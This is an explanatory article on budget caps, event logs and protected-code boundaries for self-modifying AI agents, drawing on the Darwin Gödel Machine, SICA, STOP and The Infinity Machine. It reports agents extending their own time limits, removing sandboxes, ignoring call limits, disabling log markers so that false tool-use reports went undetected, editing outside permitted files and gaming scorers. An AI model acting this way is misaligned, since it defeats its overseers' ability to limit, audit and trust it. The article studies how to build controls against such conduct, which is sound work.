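# Budget Caps and Event Logs as Controls on AI Agents That Modify Themselves

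## How an AI agent changes itself

A self-modifying AI agent is software that calls a language model and can rewrite parts of itself, test the new version and continue from that version. Researchers have been building such agents since about 2023, mostly for programming work. Most published agents edit their own instructions, tools and code, and a few edit the model's weights.

Engineers commonly put two controls on AI agents that modify themselves. A budget cap is a fixed limit on the money, tokens (the word fragments providers count to meter model use), time, compute or actions that a run can use. A run is one execution of the agent, from launch to stop, and it ends when it reaches the cap. An event log is a time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls, edits, test results and decisions. How useful either control is depends on what the agent can change and how a change takes effect.

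### The agent and its parts

An agent is a language model together with the program that calls it in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The weights are the trained numbers inside the model, and ordinarily only training changes them. The scaffold, which many recent papers call the harness, is everything else, including code, prompts, tools and memory files. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. It treats self-improvement as a series of generations A₀, A₁, A₂, …, each a basis for further changes.

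An agent makes a self-modification when it changes its own scaffold or weights in a way that affects its later behaviour. A coding agent does this when it rewrites its file-editing tool, but not when it fixes a bug in a customer's program.

Editing its scaffold can greatly change how an agent behaves. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, review comparisons in which the same model ran inside different production scaffolds. The typical failures (quitting before testing the work, repeating a failed command, overflowing the model's context) varied with the scaffold's design rather than the model family, and the number of tokens used per solved task could differ tenfold. This makes it harder to set a budget cap, because an agent that edits its scaffold may also change how quickly it spends its budget.

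### One turn of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code while its underlying model stays frozen. It is a good example because *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes every step.

Each turn begins with the choice of a parent. The system keeps an archive of earlier generations and draws from it at random, with a bias towards agents that score well and have few offspring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a similar rule in the successor system. An agent with score α and n working offspring gets the weight

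w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where m is the mean score of the three best agents so far, and its chance of selection is its share of all the weights. Suppose m is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.50 and already has four offspring gets 0.73 × 0.20, or about 0.15. One that scores 0.30 and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly twice as likely to become the next parent. The designers want this, because it keeps the search from settling too early. It also means that the next version need not descend from the newest or the best one, and anyone following the run has a branching tree to follow.

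The next step is to propose a change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model receives a fixed prompt with the agent's code, the agent's log from one benchmark task, the patch the agent wrote and the official test results. The model must then propose one improvement in the form of a work order. The Hyperagents prompt is a single sentence that permits changes anywhere in the codebase. The agent also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left, so the model's input includes the remaining budget while it edits.

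The parent then carries out the proposal like any other programming job, except that it edits its own repository. The parent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit. This produces a child agent with changed code, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

A scorer, the program that grades a new generation, runs the child on benchmark tasks. Because full benchmark runs are expensive, Zhang and colleagues tested each child of the Darwin Gödel Machine in stages, starting with 10 tasks and adding 50 more if it could still edit code. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python repositories, they gave 200 tasks only to children that solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two. Scores based on fewer tasks are less certain. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its measured rate over 60 tasks will typically be off by about six percentage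 points (one standard error) by chance.

A gate then keeps or discards the child. The gate is the check that a proposed self-modification must pass before it takes effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gate is lenient. A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best final agent in the SWE-bench run had two such lower-scoring children among its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the system in *Self-Harness* (2026) is stricter and accepts a change only if it improves results on the training tasks and does not worsen them on a separate validation set.

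*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does household tasks in a text environment and edits its own weights between work sessions. The agent compares each edited version with the unchanged version on the same tasks and random seeds. Before it can keep an edit, the result must be confirmed on 256 reserved tasks. It kept one edit in four sessions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran this loop 80 times, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, and its success rate on the benchmark subset rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers ran another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the original scaffold, it scored 19.0%. In the best scaffold from the run, it scored 59.5%, so the gain evidently came from the scaffold. A preset number of rounds is already a cap, but a loose one, because it doesn't limit what each round can cost.

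### What can change, and what a reader can see of it

| What changes | Example | System and source | Readable text difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions for reviewing papers went from a "rigorous" persona to staged checklists with decision rules | Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| Tool | A file editor that could only replace whole files gained viewing by line and replacement of single strings | Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
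| Memory | A stored note records that generation 65 had over-corrected the paper reviewer | Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues | Yes, if the log covers memory files |
| Code | The agent makes several attempts at a task and a further model call picks the best | Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| Procedure that proposes changes | A new performance tracker compares scores across generations to guide the next edit | Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
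| Weights | The agent alters one array of numbers in an early layer of the model | Household agent, Fan and colleagues | No, apart from the few lines of code that made the edit |

Prompts, tools, workflow code and the procedure for proposing changes are all stored in text files, so a diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new) shows what changed. Memory in Hyperagents is also text, but it grows as the agent works, and a log of code diffs alone would not record that growth. An agent can also add tools during a task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mentions Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it solves a problem. One log entry per accepted generation is not detailed enough for such an agent.

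The household agent edited its model's weights because it often reasoned until its reply hit the token limit, which wasted the step. It found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated concise replies from cut-off ones, then added a rank-one term to one weight matrix, changing W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Anyone can read the three lines of code that made the edit, but a reader couldn't predict from them, or from the altered matrix, that replies would get shorter. Fan and colleagues had to measure the effect. On held-out tasks, the share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

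Ordinary training leaves even less to read. The system in *SIA* (2026) improves its scaffold until the gains level off, then trains the model's weights. A log of the training stage can hold the data, the settings and a copy of the resulting weights, but it contains no short edit to inspect. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built SICA, an agent that edits its own scaffold, with extensive facilities for watching it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, they consider such facilities plainly inadequate on their own once the weights also change.

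Someone who can read a change to an agent's scaffold may still not foresee its effect. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* points out that inspecting a scaffold does not establish what the agent can do with it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that seems clearly useful and works well in one setup but may confuse the agent in another.

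### From proof to testing

Self-rewriting programs were proposed before language models existed, and the best-known theoretical design had a much stricter test for accepting changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that searches for a rewrite of its own code together with a proof that switching now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. It makes the rewrite only if it finds such a proof. Utility is the expected sum of future rewards over the machine's remaining life, taking into account the resources used for computing, including the proof search. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching for a better rewrite, so a rewrite passes only if making it now is provably better than waiting. The machine therefore misses every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements are unprovable in principle, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and a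 machine with limited time and memory will fail to prove many more.

Later systems do not require a proof that a change is an improvement. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small program, the improver I, that asks a language model L for better solutions to a task and returns the best one. It then applies the improver to its own code: Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), where û is the average score that an improver achieves on a set of tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA (both 2025) extended the method to whole coding agents that test each new version on benchmarks. Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure that proposes changes, which was partly fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

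Testing made these systems practical, but it lets bad changes through. Zelikman and colleagues found that average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell when the same loop used two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

Budget caps and event logs matter more here than they would for a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's design counted the computation spent on searching in its utility function, so a search that used more than it was worth would, in theory, lower the machine's utility. It also produced a checkable proof for every rewrite. A loop that runs on benchmark scores doesn't necessarily have either feature. SICA includes cost and time in the score it uses to rank its versions, but someone still has to decide when the whole run stops, and to keep a record of what was tried if anyone is to find out later why generation 40 behaves as it does.

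All these systems differ from a laboratory's use of its models to help build their successors, which is also called self-improvement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Building a new model this way involves many people and many separate runs, so a cap on any one run would have little effect. The published evidence is mostly about agents that edit their own scaffolds. Zelikman and colleagues declined to call STOP full recursive self-improvement because the model itself stayed the same, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper left retraining to future work. For Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues caution that results with frozen models and fixed tasks do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. How far the lessons from these agents apply to a laboratory is an open question.

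### What a cap and a log can do

A budget cap limits how much searching and editing an agent can do. If each round costs at least c for proposing and applying a change and at least e for scoring it, a budget B pays for at most B/(c + e) rounds. An alert that spending has reached some threshold doesn't limit the number of rounds, because the run continues.

The amount an agent spends on changing itself is a poor measure of the change's effect. The session in which the household agent made its one lasting edit took 7.7 hours on a single graphics processor, and that edit affects every step the agent takes afterwards. Deleting one line that contains a safety check would cost almost nothing.

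Shah and Kathrotia express the aim of such systems as an optimisation problem: choose the scaffold h that solves the most tasks on average, subject to E[C] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1. C is the token cost of a task, and G is the gate, which checks among other things that h does no worse than the starting scaffold h₀ on validation tasks. The formula usefully separates cost from quality. As written, however, B limits only the average cost of running the agent on a task, so it is not a budget cap in the sense above. Single tasks may go well over B, and the cost of searching for h is not counted, so an operator who enforced only this constraint could still get a very large bill.

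An event log lets people reconstruct what changed and in what order. For Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code differences, failures and evaluation results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves each version's line of descent, which makes it possible to roll back to an earlier generation. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that freezing the model guarantees that improvement will eventually reach a ceiling, but not that behaviour will be steady until then, and that audits should therefore track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. All of these uses depend on the entries being accurate and on someone reading them.

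Budget caps and event logs don't check whether a change is good. The scorer and the gate do, but they can evaluate only what their tasks measure. For example, a smaller version of the household agent, with 9 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, edited its own weights without obtaining a test result. A cap would have allowed the edit as long as it stayed within budget, and a log would have recorded it. The confirmation test on reserved tasks rejected it.

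Both controls fail if the agent can rewrite them. In *Hyperagents*, the agent cannot edit the scorer, the task data, the model or the limit on iterations. The agent in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* likewise runs on a fixed interface that calls the model, executes the commands and records the whole run. Code that the agent cannot edit is protected code. The agent in *Hyperagents* also wrote itself a performance tracker, which looks much like a log and may well help it improve, but the agent can edit the tracker, so an auditor should not rely on it.

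## Keeping the limits and the log out of the agent's reach

Before setting a budget cap or designing a log, developers have to decide which files the agent may edit and which code is protected. An agent can remove a limit by accident, for example by deleting a check while cleaning up old code, and the effect is the same as if it had removed the check deliberately.

Ganesan (2026) proposes in *Infinity Machine* that an agent should be able to edit anything it could have a good reason to change, except anything that would let it alter its own grade. The spending meter and the log writer need the same protection, because an agent that controls them can hide what it spent or did. The rule is harder to apply to files that fit both descriptions, such as tests, which an agent has good reason to write but which people also use to grade it.

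### What agents did to controls within their reach

In SICA, the agent could edit its own safeguard. Robeyns and colleagues gave the agent an overseer, a language model that runs alongside it and checks on it every 30 seconds by default. The overseer reads the calls between the agent and its sub-agents, as well as model messages and tool results. It can warn the agent and cancel a run that is stuck or has drifted off its task. Robeyns and colleagues state that the tools, sub-agents and oversight mechanisms were all open to self-improvement. Two of the benchmarks were also in the agent's own codebase.

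Yet Robeyns and colleagues rest their safety argument largely on people being able to watch the system, and they name the overseer as one way to do so. SICA ranks its versions partly by cost and speed, so an edit that made the overseer check less often might look like an improvement. They describe the agent's ability to edit the overseer as a design feature, not an incident. They suggest that the overseer could run on a different model from the agent's, which would help if the agent's model had a blind spot but not if the agent edited the overseer's prompt.

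The AI Scientist is an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. It edits experiment code, not its own scaffold, so it isn't self-modifying in the sense used here, but its time limit was in code it could change. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran past the limit, the agent in some cases tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The paper gives no rate. In another run, the agent's code kept relaunching itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in.

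*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode, includes the developers' statement that the agent had two hours for each execution, and describes the time limits as hardcoded. An agent that can edit the code can change a hardcoded limit. The original paper reports that sandboxing was minimal and recommends containers, restricted internet access and storage limits.

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a model removes a safeguard. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 independent improvements to STOP's starting program, which ran candidate solutions in a sandbox. A simple text search for programs that appeared to run code outside the sandbox flagged 0.42% of GPT-4's (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 0.57%) and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's (0.07% to 0.21%). There is no sign that adding a warning to the starting program helped. The rates with the warning were 0.46% and 0.17%, and neither difference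 was statistically significant. When the generated code included a reason for removing the sandbox, it was efficiency or something similar.

A rate of 0.42% per proposal is small, but a self-modifying agent makes many proposals. Over 80 proposals, one for each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the chance of at least one such program would be 1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁸⁰, or about 29%, if the proposals were independent. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate for current agents, because both models date from 2023 and a text search finds only the plainest cases.

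Zelikman and colleagues limited the number of model calls and evaluations in STOP's starting program but did not strictly enforce those limits. They observed, without giving a number, that most generated programs kept to the limits at first, but the programs that ignored them did better, so the loop picked those as improvements. Selection can thus make a rare violation common, because later generations descend from the selected programs. The models also often left the written limits out when they revised the program, with simplification as the stated reason, and at least one proposal tried to set up a new connection to the model with a larger allowance.

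A log can fail in the same way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) includes an experiment in which the agent was supposed to stop reporting tool use that never happened. A checking program looked for markers that the logging code wrote whenever the agent used a tool. One version scored highly without fixing the problem. It had stopped logging the markers, against an explicit instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect false reports.

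The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent during self-modification, and they found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions weren't hidden. Hiding them evidently wasn't enough, because the agent still controlled what the functions read. A protected log writer has the same weakness if it only records what editable code reports to it.

### The Infinity Machine's boundary

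The Infinity Machine is Ganesan's one-person project, an agent for research problems whose answers can be checked with a program or a set of data. It runs from a laptop and a cloud account. Ganesan built it around the division between editable and protected files, and calls the editable files the genome and the protected files the kernel.

The genome holds the prompts, the tools and their tests, reusable skills, and a playbook of lessons, each with a confidence value and the runs that support it. It also holds the instructions of the meta agent, the agent that proposes changes, so the procedure for self-modification is editable too. The kernel holds the scorers, the gate, the budget code, the reward log, a background program that keeps long jobs running, and the archive of earlier generations, which the operator can roll back to.

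Agents work inside containers, which are isolated environments with their own view of the file system. A folder is visible in a container only if someone mounts it there. The kernel mounts the genome, the public part of the task and a folder with the parent solution and public scores. It never mounts its own code, the scorers, the hidden test data or the credentials, so the agent can't read or edit them. The container's root file system is read-only and its network connection is off by default.

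The kernel also records tool calls itself and scores each solution in a separate sandbox, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. Before every model call, it checks what the run has spent against a cap, which is $4 by default. An agent that changed its own prompts and tools would still face the same check at its next call.

A self-modification passes through several checks. The meta agent reads evidence from recent runs and proposes one edit, stating the evidence, the cause of the weakness and the improvements it predicts. The kernel first inspects the files without running them. The edit may change at most 12 files, all in the genome, and every kernel file must be byte-for-byte identical to the original. This last check partly duplicates the protection the containers provide, but it would catch a change that a misconfigured container let through.

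The kernel then runs the new generation on two sets of small programming tasks. The meta agent may learn from the held-in set (reading a data format, a route-planning problem and graph colouring). The held-out set, which is there to catch changes that help only on familiar tasks, consists of merging intervals and packing bins. If s is a score, C the cost of running the tasks and a prime marks the new generation, the gate requires

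s′_in ≥ s_in − 0.03, s′_out ≥ s_out − 0.03 and C′ ≤ 1.5 C.

The 0.03 allowance is for noise. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, presumably because a jump that large is more likely to come from a scoring error than from a better agent.

### The one edit that reached the gate

Ganesan reports a single gated attempt at self-modification. It consisted of four pieces of playbook advice that the system had drawn from notes on its first 16 research runs. One was for the agent to look for search methods not tried in earlier runs, and another was to test a restricted search for about a minute before committing a large budget.

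| Check | Limit | Result for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Editable files only, at most 12, with the kernel unchanged | Passed |
| Held-in score | May fall by at most 0.03 | Rose from 0.927 to 0.944 |
| Held-out score | May fall by at most 0.03 | Stayed at 1.000 |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times the current generation's | Rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times |
| Unusual gain | Above 0.3 waits for a person | Not triggered |

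The gate rejected the edit because it cost too much. The edit consisted of four sentences of advice and changed no code, but the advice led the agent to run more experiments, which doubled its spending. A check that only looked for dangerous code would have found nothing wrong. Ganesan notes that the gain of 0.017 is within the noise, because the gate ran each task with only one random seed, and does not settle whether such a gain would be worth twice the money.

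The thresholds also have limits. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the current generation already had 0.927 and 1.000, so no edit on these tasks could have gained more than 0.3 and triggered the rule that calls in a person. The cost rule is relative to the current generation, so permitted increases can compound. Three accepted edits, each at the limit, would multiply the original cost by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the gate can't replace a fixed cap in dollars. Grading adds its own expense. This one test took 57 minutes and cost $8.22, roughly 5% of what Ganesan spent on model use for all fourteen research problems.

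One rejection on cost is weak evidence that the boundary as a whole works. In an earlier trial run the meta agent proposed no change, and in the session that tested the playbook it didn't get a turn. All the research results came from the original genome. The gate has therefore never been tested on an edit that tried to alter the scorer or the meter. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or leave a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically and says that this is not a measured rate. The agents did game lenient scorers four times without editing them.

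An agent may also have written the code that is write-protected. Ganesan later added an autonomous mode in which an agent chooses the research problem and writes the scorer for it. The kernel tests the scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent looks for invalid solutions that the scorer accepts. If the scorer passes both checks, the kernel installs it without a person's approval.

In one of three autonomous runs, these checks passed a scorer that gave better results lower scores. The task was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The record scored 0.4545, but a new record of 179 would have scored about 0.364. Making the scorer read-only would have preserved this error. No agent beat the record, so the error didn't hide a discovery.

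### Instructions, catalogues and separate systems

The easiest boundary to set is an instruction in the prompt. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes a system, ELITE, that makes seven different changes to the same parent agent and then combines the compatible ones. ELITE's prompts for both steps include an instruction not to modify tests or evaluation code. ELITE also uses Python scripts to check that each change stays within the permitted files and that the code compiles and loads, and it runs each modified agent in its own Docker container.

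In one run, the scripts passed 41 of 48 exploratory changes and rejected seven. One of the seven had gone outside the permitted files despite the instruction, so the instruction alone would not have stopped it. One case in 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 11%, so it is weak evidence of how often models disobey. The other six were usable changes that an over-strict type check rejected by mistake.

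That matches what happened with STOP's warning and the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers. Instructions are worth including because most proposals seem to follow them and they take almost no effort to add. But they work only if the model follows them, and this is the same model the control is supposed to limit. The loop may also reward proposals that ignore them.

A fixed catalogue of permitted changes is stricter. The agent chooses a change from the catalogue, and code it can't edit carries it out. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) describes a simulated testbed, GuardrailLoop, that works this way. People can test every item in advance, and if no item alters the budget, the agent can't use the catalogue to request a larger one. This protection holds only if the catalogue is the agent's only way to make changes. An agent with a command line and write access to the files can bypass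 it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives the agent somewhat more freedom. Its system divides the work of improving a prompt among several agents. One diagnoses the failures but may not suggest new wording. Another turns the diagnosis into a structured patch of a few edits. This second agent has no tools, never sees the evaluation code and can't apply its own patch. Only a coordinating agent can run evaluations, write files and apply an approved change. Ordinary code can therefore check every consequential action at one point, but because the coordinator holds all the power, the arrangement is only as strong as those checks.

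The strongest of these boundaries is one that the operating system or another machine enforces. Whatever the model produces, the agent's process cannot write to the protected files, or cannot access them at all. *SelfSearch* (2026) shows that such a boundary can still leave the agent a lot of freedom. The agent may change its whole repository, including its instructions, its tools and the way it organises a task, but it must call the model through a runtime outside the repository. The runtime fixes the model, its settings and the execution limits, and it records the agent's reasoning, tool actions and their outcomes.

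The runtime carries out the calls, so it can log them without relying on the agent to report them. This avoids the weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where the agent's own code produced the evidence. A spending meter should likewise sit on the only path to the model, and the agent should hold no credentials for another path. Otherwise the meter could miss some of the spending even if the agent can't edit it.

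Permissions can also separate reading from writing. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), agents that search for better computing kernels (small, heavily used numerical programs) can query an archive of earlier attempts but not change it, so they can learn from the record but can't improve their own entries. Only an evaluation can add a result, and only for a correct program. The people who run the search watch a dashboard that draws on a separate copy, which the agents can't see.

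When agents start other agents, the boundary must also cover the descendants. *L3M* (2026) does this with grants. A child agent gets fewer permissions than its parent and can spend only from the budget that the parent lends it. The parent can read its descendants' logs and try out new versions of the files that define their roles, but no grant lets an agent write to the official version, which a person publishes. *L3M* also warns that an agent can raise its score by changing the evaluator or by weakening the statement of a theorem that the system is supposed to prove, so even a formal proof shows little if the agent can edit that statement.

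Separation by the operating system depends on someone configuring the permissions and containers correctly, and a mistake can expose the protected files to the agent without any visible sign. With a separate machine, fewer things can go wrong, but it requires more equipment and slows communication. Neither approach protects a file that someone has mistakenly stored where the agent can change it.

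### What a narrow editable area rules out

A smaller editable area leaves fewer changes to inspect, but it also rules out some improvements. In The Infinity Machine, for example, each research agent gets a named strategy, such as rewriting the main algorithm or speeding up its data structures. The kernel chooses strategies based on how often each has beaten the parent solution. The list of strategies is part of the kernel, so the agent can't add to it.

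The original list of strategies suited mathematical problems poorly. Over the first 16 runs, one strategy earned an average reward of 0.4 in five attempts, and the others earned nothing in a total of eleven. With only four to six attempts per session, the kernel had little chance to learn which strategies to avoid. Ganesan eventually wrote new strategies by hand. On one quantum computing problem, a session with the old list found nothing. The next session used the new list and found a ten-term solution, two terms shorter than the best known.

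The comparison isn't clean, because the second session cost $7.29 and the first $2.33, Ganesan also updated the agents' notes after each session, and there was only one session of each kind. Even so, Ganesan counts these hand-made changes among the decisive ones. The rule for dividing the files didn't require them to be off limits, because a strategy affects how an agent searches but not the grade. Ganesan now plans to let the system propose strategies through the gate.

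SICA, by contrast, kept its overseer in the editable area. The improvements that Robeyns and colleagues describe in file editing and code navigation came from better tools, so protecting the overseer would not have prevented them. *SelfSearch* keeps its limits, records and grading outside a fully editable repository. These systems suggest that protecting only the controls prevents few improvements, and that most of the loss comes from protecting other things along with them.

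Keeping the limits and the log out of the agent's reach doesn't mean an operator should let it change everything else at once. Operators with little time to check each change may prefer to allow only a catalogue of small ones. This makes inspection easier but narrows the search, because a system that can only adjust a few settings will never find an improvement that requires a new tool.

Protected code also has faults, and the agent can't repair them. Two programs in the Infinity Machine's kernel looked for finished runs in the wrong place, so nothing from the first 16 runs reached the system's memory until someone fixed the programs. Agents can at least report such faults. In one session, both research agents found that the checking program Ganesan had given them crashed because parts of it were unfilled. They worked around the problem and reported it. An operator can give agents a place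 to file such reports and have a person decide whether to change the protected code.

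## Choosing what to limit and how much to allow

A cap in the wrong unit can fail even when nobody tampers with it. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) gave SICA a budget of 800 benchmark evaluations. After 360, its requests to the model grew too long and it failed repeatedly, which they list as an infinite loop. A time limit would have stopped the run, but the evaluation limit couldn't because SICA was no longer making any evaluations.

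An operator therefore has to decide what to count, over what period to count it and how much to allow.

### What each unit limits

| Unit | What a cap in this unit limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The total cost of everything the meter prices | Costs outside the meter, and changes in price |
| Tokens | The text that the model reads and writes | Price differences between kinds of token, and hardware costs |
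| Model calls | How often the agent uses the model | The length of each call |
| Tool actions | Commands, file edits and web requests | How much work one command starts |
| Wall-clock time | How long a run lasts, even if it is stuck | Work done in parallel |
| GPU-hours | Training and other work on graphics processors | Model use bought from a provider |
| Files changed | The breadth of one edit | The effect of the edit, and the number of edits |
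| Generations | The number of accepted changes | The cost of each change, and rejected attempts |

Dollars are the best main unit for most operators because they put model calls, rented hardware and other services on one scale, but the meter has to include all of them. When Ganesan had the Infinity Machine train a small language model, the agents' model use cost $9.47 and the graphics processor cost about $25 or more. A cap on model use alone would have covered little more than a quarter of the bill.

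Token caps are easy to set, but a single token count can be a poor measure of cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks with the Kimi K3 model. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, largely because most of the input was cached text that the provider billed at a discount. Doubling the output alone would have raised the token count by under 3% and the bill by about half. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), however, reports that input dominated the cost even with caching. The split depends on the model, the price list and the caching, so an operator who caps tokens should count uncached input, cached input and output separately.

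Counting model calls works fairly well for an agent whose scaffold stays the same. In Smékal's successful runs, turns and cost had a correlation of 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. A self-modifying agent can weaken that relationship by rewriting its scaffold to send more text with each call. A cap on tool actions can fail in a similar way, because a single command can start a program that runs for hours.

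A time limit will end a stuck run, but it doesn't limit how much work an agent does in parallel. Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new step whenever a processor becomes free, so it can do far more work in an hour on 20 processors than on one.

Only the last two units in the table count changes to the agent, and both are crude. A limit on files did not stop the Infinity Machine's costly four-sentence edit. Counting generations can understate the number of changes. Wang and colleagues found that one agent had rewritten itself to refine its work repeatedly, and so made several self-modifications in what the system counted as a single step.

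Each unit misses something, so it makes sense to combine a few. A dollar cap can limit total spending, a time limit can stop a stuck run, and a limit on generations lets the people in charge know how many changes they may have to inspect.

### From a single call to a whole line of generations

A cap in the same unit can cover one call, one run, one day or every generation of the agent since the first. A cap on each call, usually a maximum reply length, keeps one step from using much of the budget but doesn't limit the number of calls.

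Similarly, a cap on each run doesn't limit the total spent on a problem. Under the Infinity Machine's default cap of $4 a run, Ganesan spent $19.72 on a quantum circuit design problem and about $58 on a search for planets, because each took many runs.

Daily caps limit the rate of spending. They are useful against a fault that starts on a Friday evening, but a cap of $100 a day still permits $36,500 a year.

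A self-modifying agent also needs a cap on total spending across all its generations. A new run can start from the last accepted generation, so it keeps the earlier improvements while its spending count resets to zero. Four consecutive runs capped at $2,000 each could spend $8,000 on one continuous process of self-modification. The total should include rejected changes and abandoned branches, since the operator paid for those too.

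Caps over different spans work best together. Suppose an operator allows $20 a run, $100 a day and $2,000 for the line. The daily cap makes the line's budget last at least 20 days, which gives people time to look at the changes. The cap on the line prevents the process from continuing for years at a rate nobody notices.

### What SICA did with $7,000

Robeyns and colleagues published the approximate total cost of a self-modification run and the results of every iteration, so readers can work out what a smaller budget would have achieved.

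The researchers started with a working coding agent, built mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran it through 15 iterations. In each one, the system scored the newest agent on a set of benchmarks and picked the best agent so far. That agent read the archive of earlier versions and results, chose an improvement and made it, which could take about an hour. The benchmarks included 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two sets the researchers made themselves, one on editing files and one on finding definitions in a codebase.

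The run cost about $7,000 in model use. The score on the SWE-bench questions rose unevenly from 17% to a high of 53% at iteration 14. It was 22% after three iterations, 38% after four, 27% after eight and 47% after nine, and it fell to 27% at iteration 13. LiveCodeBench scores rose much less, from 65% to 71%.

To decide which agent was best, the system used a utility formula:

U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − min(1, d/$10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300 s)),

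where s is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, d is the average cost of a problem in dollars and t is the time in seconds. Saving $1 a problem adds 0.025 to U. So does saving 30 seconds, or raising the score by five percentage points. An edit that made the agent $1 cheaper and four points less accurate would therefore have counted as an improvement.

A cost term like this rewards lower spending but doesn't cap it. The penalty stops growing at $10, so an agent that costs $50 a problem gets the same penalty as one that costs $12. Like Shah and Kathrotia's constraint, the formula also leaves out the cost of changing the agent, so it doesn't limit the total bill.

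The system cancelled any agent that reached 300 seconds on a problem and halved the agent's utility for that problem. Robeyns and colleagues write that they also capped cost at $10 a problem, but they describe cancelling agents only for reaching the time limit.

Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the time limit held down the early scores, especially on long tasks such as those in SWE-bench, and they attribute much of the initial improvement to features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper. Some of the rise from 17% to 53% may therefore have come from the agent learning to finish within five minutes. With a longer limit, the starting score might have been higher and the search might have favoured other changes. For their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the limit on each self-modification and each task from one hour to five hours to avoid eliminating stronger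 agents too early.

### If the cap had been $2,000

If the $7,000 was spread evenly over the 15 iterations, each cost about $467. A $2,000 cap would then have allowed four iterations and stopped the fifth soon after it began. The fourth scored 38%, so the operator would have spent 71% less and still kept 58% of the improvement (21 of 36 percentage points).

The 58% figure is very uncertain. With 50 questions, a score of 38% has a standard error of about seven points. The operator would have kept 39% of the gain if the true rate were 31%, and 78% if it were 45%. Iteration 4's score may also have been high by chance, since the next four iterations scored 30%, 37%, 33% and 27%. The figure also comes from a single run. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a second run could have improved much sooner or much later.

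The assumption of equal costs matters even more. The average cost of a benchmark problem ranged from $1.58 to $2.70, and iteration 4 was the most expensive. If total spending followed those figures, the run had used about $1,710 by the end of iteration 3, including the evaluation of the starting agent, and needed about $580 more for iteration 4. The $2,000 cap would then have stopped the run about halfway through iteration 4. The best fully scored agent would have been at 22%, which is 14% of the gain. This estimate is also rough, because it assumes that editing costs rose and fell with scoring costs. A cap $300 higher could have preserved 58% of the improvement instead of 14%.

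The biggest early improvement, from 22% to 38%, came in one iteration, and the next four did not exceed 38%. A budget cap limits how many attempts an agent gets but does not directly affect how much any one attempt changes. An operator worried about large jumps in ability needs a check on each new generation, such as the Infinity Machine's hold on unusually large gains.

### How the search method changes what a budget buys

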